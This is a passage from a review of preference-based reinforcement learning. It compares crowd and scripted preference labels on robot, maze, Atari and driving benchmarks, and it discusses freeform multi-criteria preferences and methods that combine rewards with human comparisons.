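| Six AntMaze datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robot-hand datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
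| Three driving tasks | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The crowd labels were about as useful as scripted ones here, but this depends on the algorithm and the reward model. With TD3BC, an offline algorithm that looks for high-valued actions close to the recorded ones, crowd labels averaged 51.9 on the walking datasets and scripted labels averaged 74.8. When a transformer replaced the ordinary reward model, crowd labels did better, averaging 71.8 compared with 63.3 for scripted ones.

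On one of the two largest AntMaze datasets, training with human crowd labels gave a clearly lower score (22.0) than training with scripted labels (49.2) or the hand-written reward (30.3). On two datasets of a hand turning a pen, training with crowd labels gave scores about 20 points below those from the hand-written reward. Scripted labels gave even lower scores there, so human error is probably not the main cause of the gap.

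Policies trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on scripted labels on each of five Atari games, but the margins were large only on Breakout and Qbert. On Breakout, crowd labels led to a score of 33.5, still far below the 79.9 achieved with the game's own reward. On Qbert, the scores were 11,302 with crowd labels and 11,013 with the game's reward. Christiano and colleagues had found Qbert difficult for human labellers. The Uni-RLHF instructions recommended at least ten minutes of play before labelling, which may have helped, but the policies also learned from recordings of a partly trained player instead of from scratch.

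### How much did the crowd labels matter?

Many of these datasets are poor tests of labels. Several of the walking datasets did badly in the wrong-reward audit, and Yuan and colleagues report no runs with zero reward. Among the robot-hand datasets, three sets of expert recordings account for about 70 per cent of the total score with crowd labels, and a policy could do well on those by copying the experts. On four others, policies score close to zero with every kind of label. That leaves the two pen datasets, where both kinds of preference label fell short.

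The human labels may also add little to the formula. Rajaram and colleagues note that Hopper's reward covers speed and stability, the same qualities Kim and colleagues asked their labellers to judge. The Uni-RLHF rules do add a criterion, because labellers must prefer a robot that walks normally to one that walks on one leg, even if the one-legged walker goes further. But the benchmark scores policies with its own formula, which may give no credit for a normal gait.

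The driving tasks look more favourable to human labels. On left turns, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for policies trained on a hand-written reward that had eight components and had been adjusted several times. In one example, the reward-trained policy drives into the car ahead, while the crowd-trained policy waits. On straight-road cruising, however, the reward-trained policies did better, by 71 to 62 per cent.

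Copying might explain much of the success on both tasks. Four fifths of the driving recordings came from an agent that succeeded 40 to 80 per cent of the time, and the rest came from one that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. Roughly 51 to 84 per cent of the driving recordings therefore show a success.

The workers also followed a list of priorities that put reaching the end and avoiding collisions ahead of speed. A program could apply most of that list, but the scripted labeller used the hand-written reward instead. Labelling the data with a program that follows the list would show whether the gain on left turns came from human judgement or from better rules.

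One smaller experiment tested how human a simulated walker looked, a quality with no obvious formula. People compared recordings of the walker on five attributes, including human likeness, and the trained policy took the desired strength of each attribute as an input. Five evaluators then watched three clips with different settings for human likeness. All five identified the most humanlike clip, and four identified the least humanlike one.

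### Freeform Preference Learning

People can find it hard to give a single overall preference between two recordings that differ in several ways. In one recording, a robot might pick up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask people to compare two full recordings on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating.

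Their reward model takes the name of the criterion $l$ as text and scores a recording $\tau$ of $T$ steps as

$$r(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(o_{1:t}, l)$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is everything the cameras have seen up to step $t$ and $g$ is a network. Each criterion adds its own Bradley-Terry loss. Because the criterion is text, labels for "speed" can also help the model judge "fast".

The policy learns to imitate every recording, good or bad, with that recording's scores included in the instruction. The scores are standardised, so if speed scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a speed score of 7 becomes 1.5. At test time, the user asks for high scores on the criteria that matter. The policy then makes new recordings, people label them, and training repeats. The method can run on a fixed dataset, but these robot tests were not purely offline.

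The table shows success rates on a real robot arm. The success-label method imitates both demonstrations and the policy recordings that people marked successful. The overall-preference row shows the version with more labels, which had as many as the new method on three tasks and fewer on folding shorts.

| Method | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
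| Copying demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Success labels | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The cube task favours the new method by design. The user names one of three bowls, but a policy with a single quality score cannot receive that choice, so about a third of its attempts should succeed by chance. Without this task, freeform preferences still lead by a wide margin, with a mean of 73 per cent against 40 for success labels and 39 for overall preferences. Labelling time does not explain this lead either. People gave about five judgements per pair of toast recordings, and each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference.

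The definition of success may explain part of the difference. When setting the table, policies trained on success labels learned where to put the plates but often dropped them. If a dropped plate counts as a failure, a method with separate labels for careful placement has an advantage.

People named their own criteria only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. For the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for judging criteria separately than for letting people invent them.

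Separate criteria can also produce new combinations of behaviour. In a simulated task with two pegs, the demonstrations placed a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The policy trained on separate criteria reached the right peg in 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for a policy trained on the same number of overall preference labels. The overall-preference policy also succeeded on the left peg in 96 per cent of attempts, although more slowly, so the ability to switch pegs on request is less distinctive than Torne and colleagues suggest. That policy probably switches pegs when asked for a low score, but this method cannot specify one of three bowls.

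### Training on rewards and preferences together

A formula can score every step, and people can notice what it leaves out, so it makes sense to use both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction that is added to it. The sum has to fit the preference labels, while a penalty keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the formula already ranks correctly. On the drawer task, if people disagree with the formula only about violent pulls, the correction can be close to zero for everything else. The penalty weakens during training in case the formula is less reliable than assumed.

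*Robometer* (2026) trains one reward model for many robot tasks on progress, success and preference labels. In an expert recording of $T$ steps, the progress label at step $t$ is $t/T$, so step 30 of 120 gets 0.25. Progress labels give the model a common scale, and preference labels teach it finer differences in quality. But progress labels measure time, so they keep rising even when the expert pauses.

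*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2025) uses a single update rule for reward and preference labels. On six control tasks, the method matched or beat a standard reward-based algorithm, but it generated its preferences from Q-values, so they only reflected what the learner had already inferred from rewards. In a separate grid-world test, the method trained on preferences alone, which were partly synthetic, and performed nearly as well as a policy with the true reward. Neither test shows what human preferences add to a reward.

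The clearest evidence that combining rewards and comparisons can work better than using either alone comes from bandit problems. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) proves that the combination can lower regret, the total loss from choosing poor options while learning, because the learner can rule out each poor option with whichever feedback adds less regret. Suppose ruling out two options adds 30 and 60 units of regret with rewards, and 50 and 20 with comparisons. The totals are 90 with rewards alone and 70 with comparisons alone, but only 50 with rewards for the first option and comparisons for the second. An offline learner with a fixed set of labels cannot make that choice. A direct offline test would train three policies on the same recordings, one with an incomplete reward formula, one with human preferences and one with both.

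Demonstrations can also show which steps deserve credit. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) compare each step of a labelled recording with expert demonstrations and give more weight to steps that closely resemble them. They report better results on simulated robot tasks than earlier methods that also used both preference labels and demonstrations.

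### Could the same person write a reward or mark success?

The goals in these experiments could often have been set without preference labels. A program scored the balancing experiment by checking the pole's angle and the cart's position, and the same check could have been the reward. A penalty for entering the forbidden region of the maze would keep the policy out, and people in the six-person study could have clicked the goal on a map. Preferences let people set these goals without programming, but the experiments do not show that comparing recordings was the quickest way to set them.

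Writing a reward formula is harder when a robot has only camera images and the goal is hygiene or careful placement, but a person could still mark each attempt as a success or failure. On the real robot arm, success labels worked about as well as overall preferences, at 37 and 34 per cent respectively.

By contrast, in a simulated task where the arm had to place two objects in the right order without dropping them, training on overall preferences reached 79 per cent, while the better of two methods trained on success labels reached 17 per cent. Few of the original recordings were complete successes, so most would have had the same success label, but comparisons could still rank one failure above another.

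People may also not know every criterion at the start. The shorts-folding labels at first depended on whether each fold happened, but as the policy improved, they came to depend on wrinkles and final alignment. Someone who wrote a reward on the first day might have left out wrinkles, although they could add that criterion later.

But a person who can compare two recordings for hygiene can probably also mark each one as hygienic or not, or rate it from 1 to 5. Torne and colleagues did not test separate success marks or ratings for each criterion. Testing these with the same criteria and labelling time would show whether the gain depends on comparisons or only on asking more specific questions.
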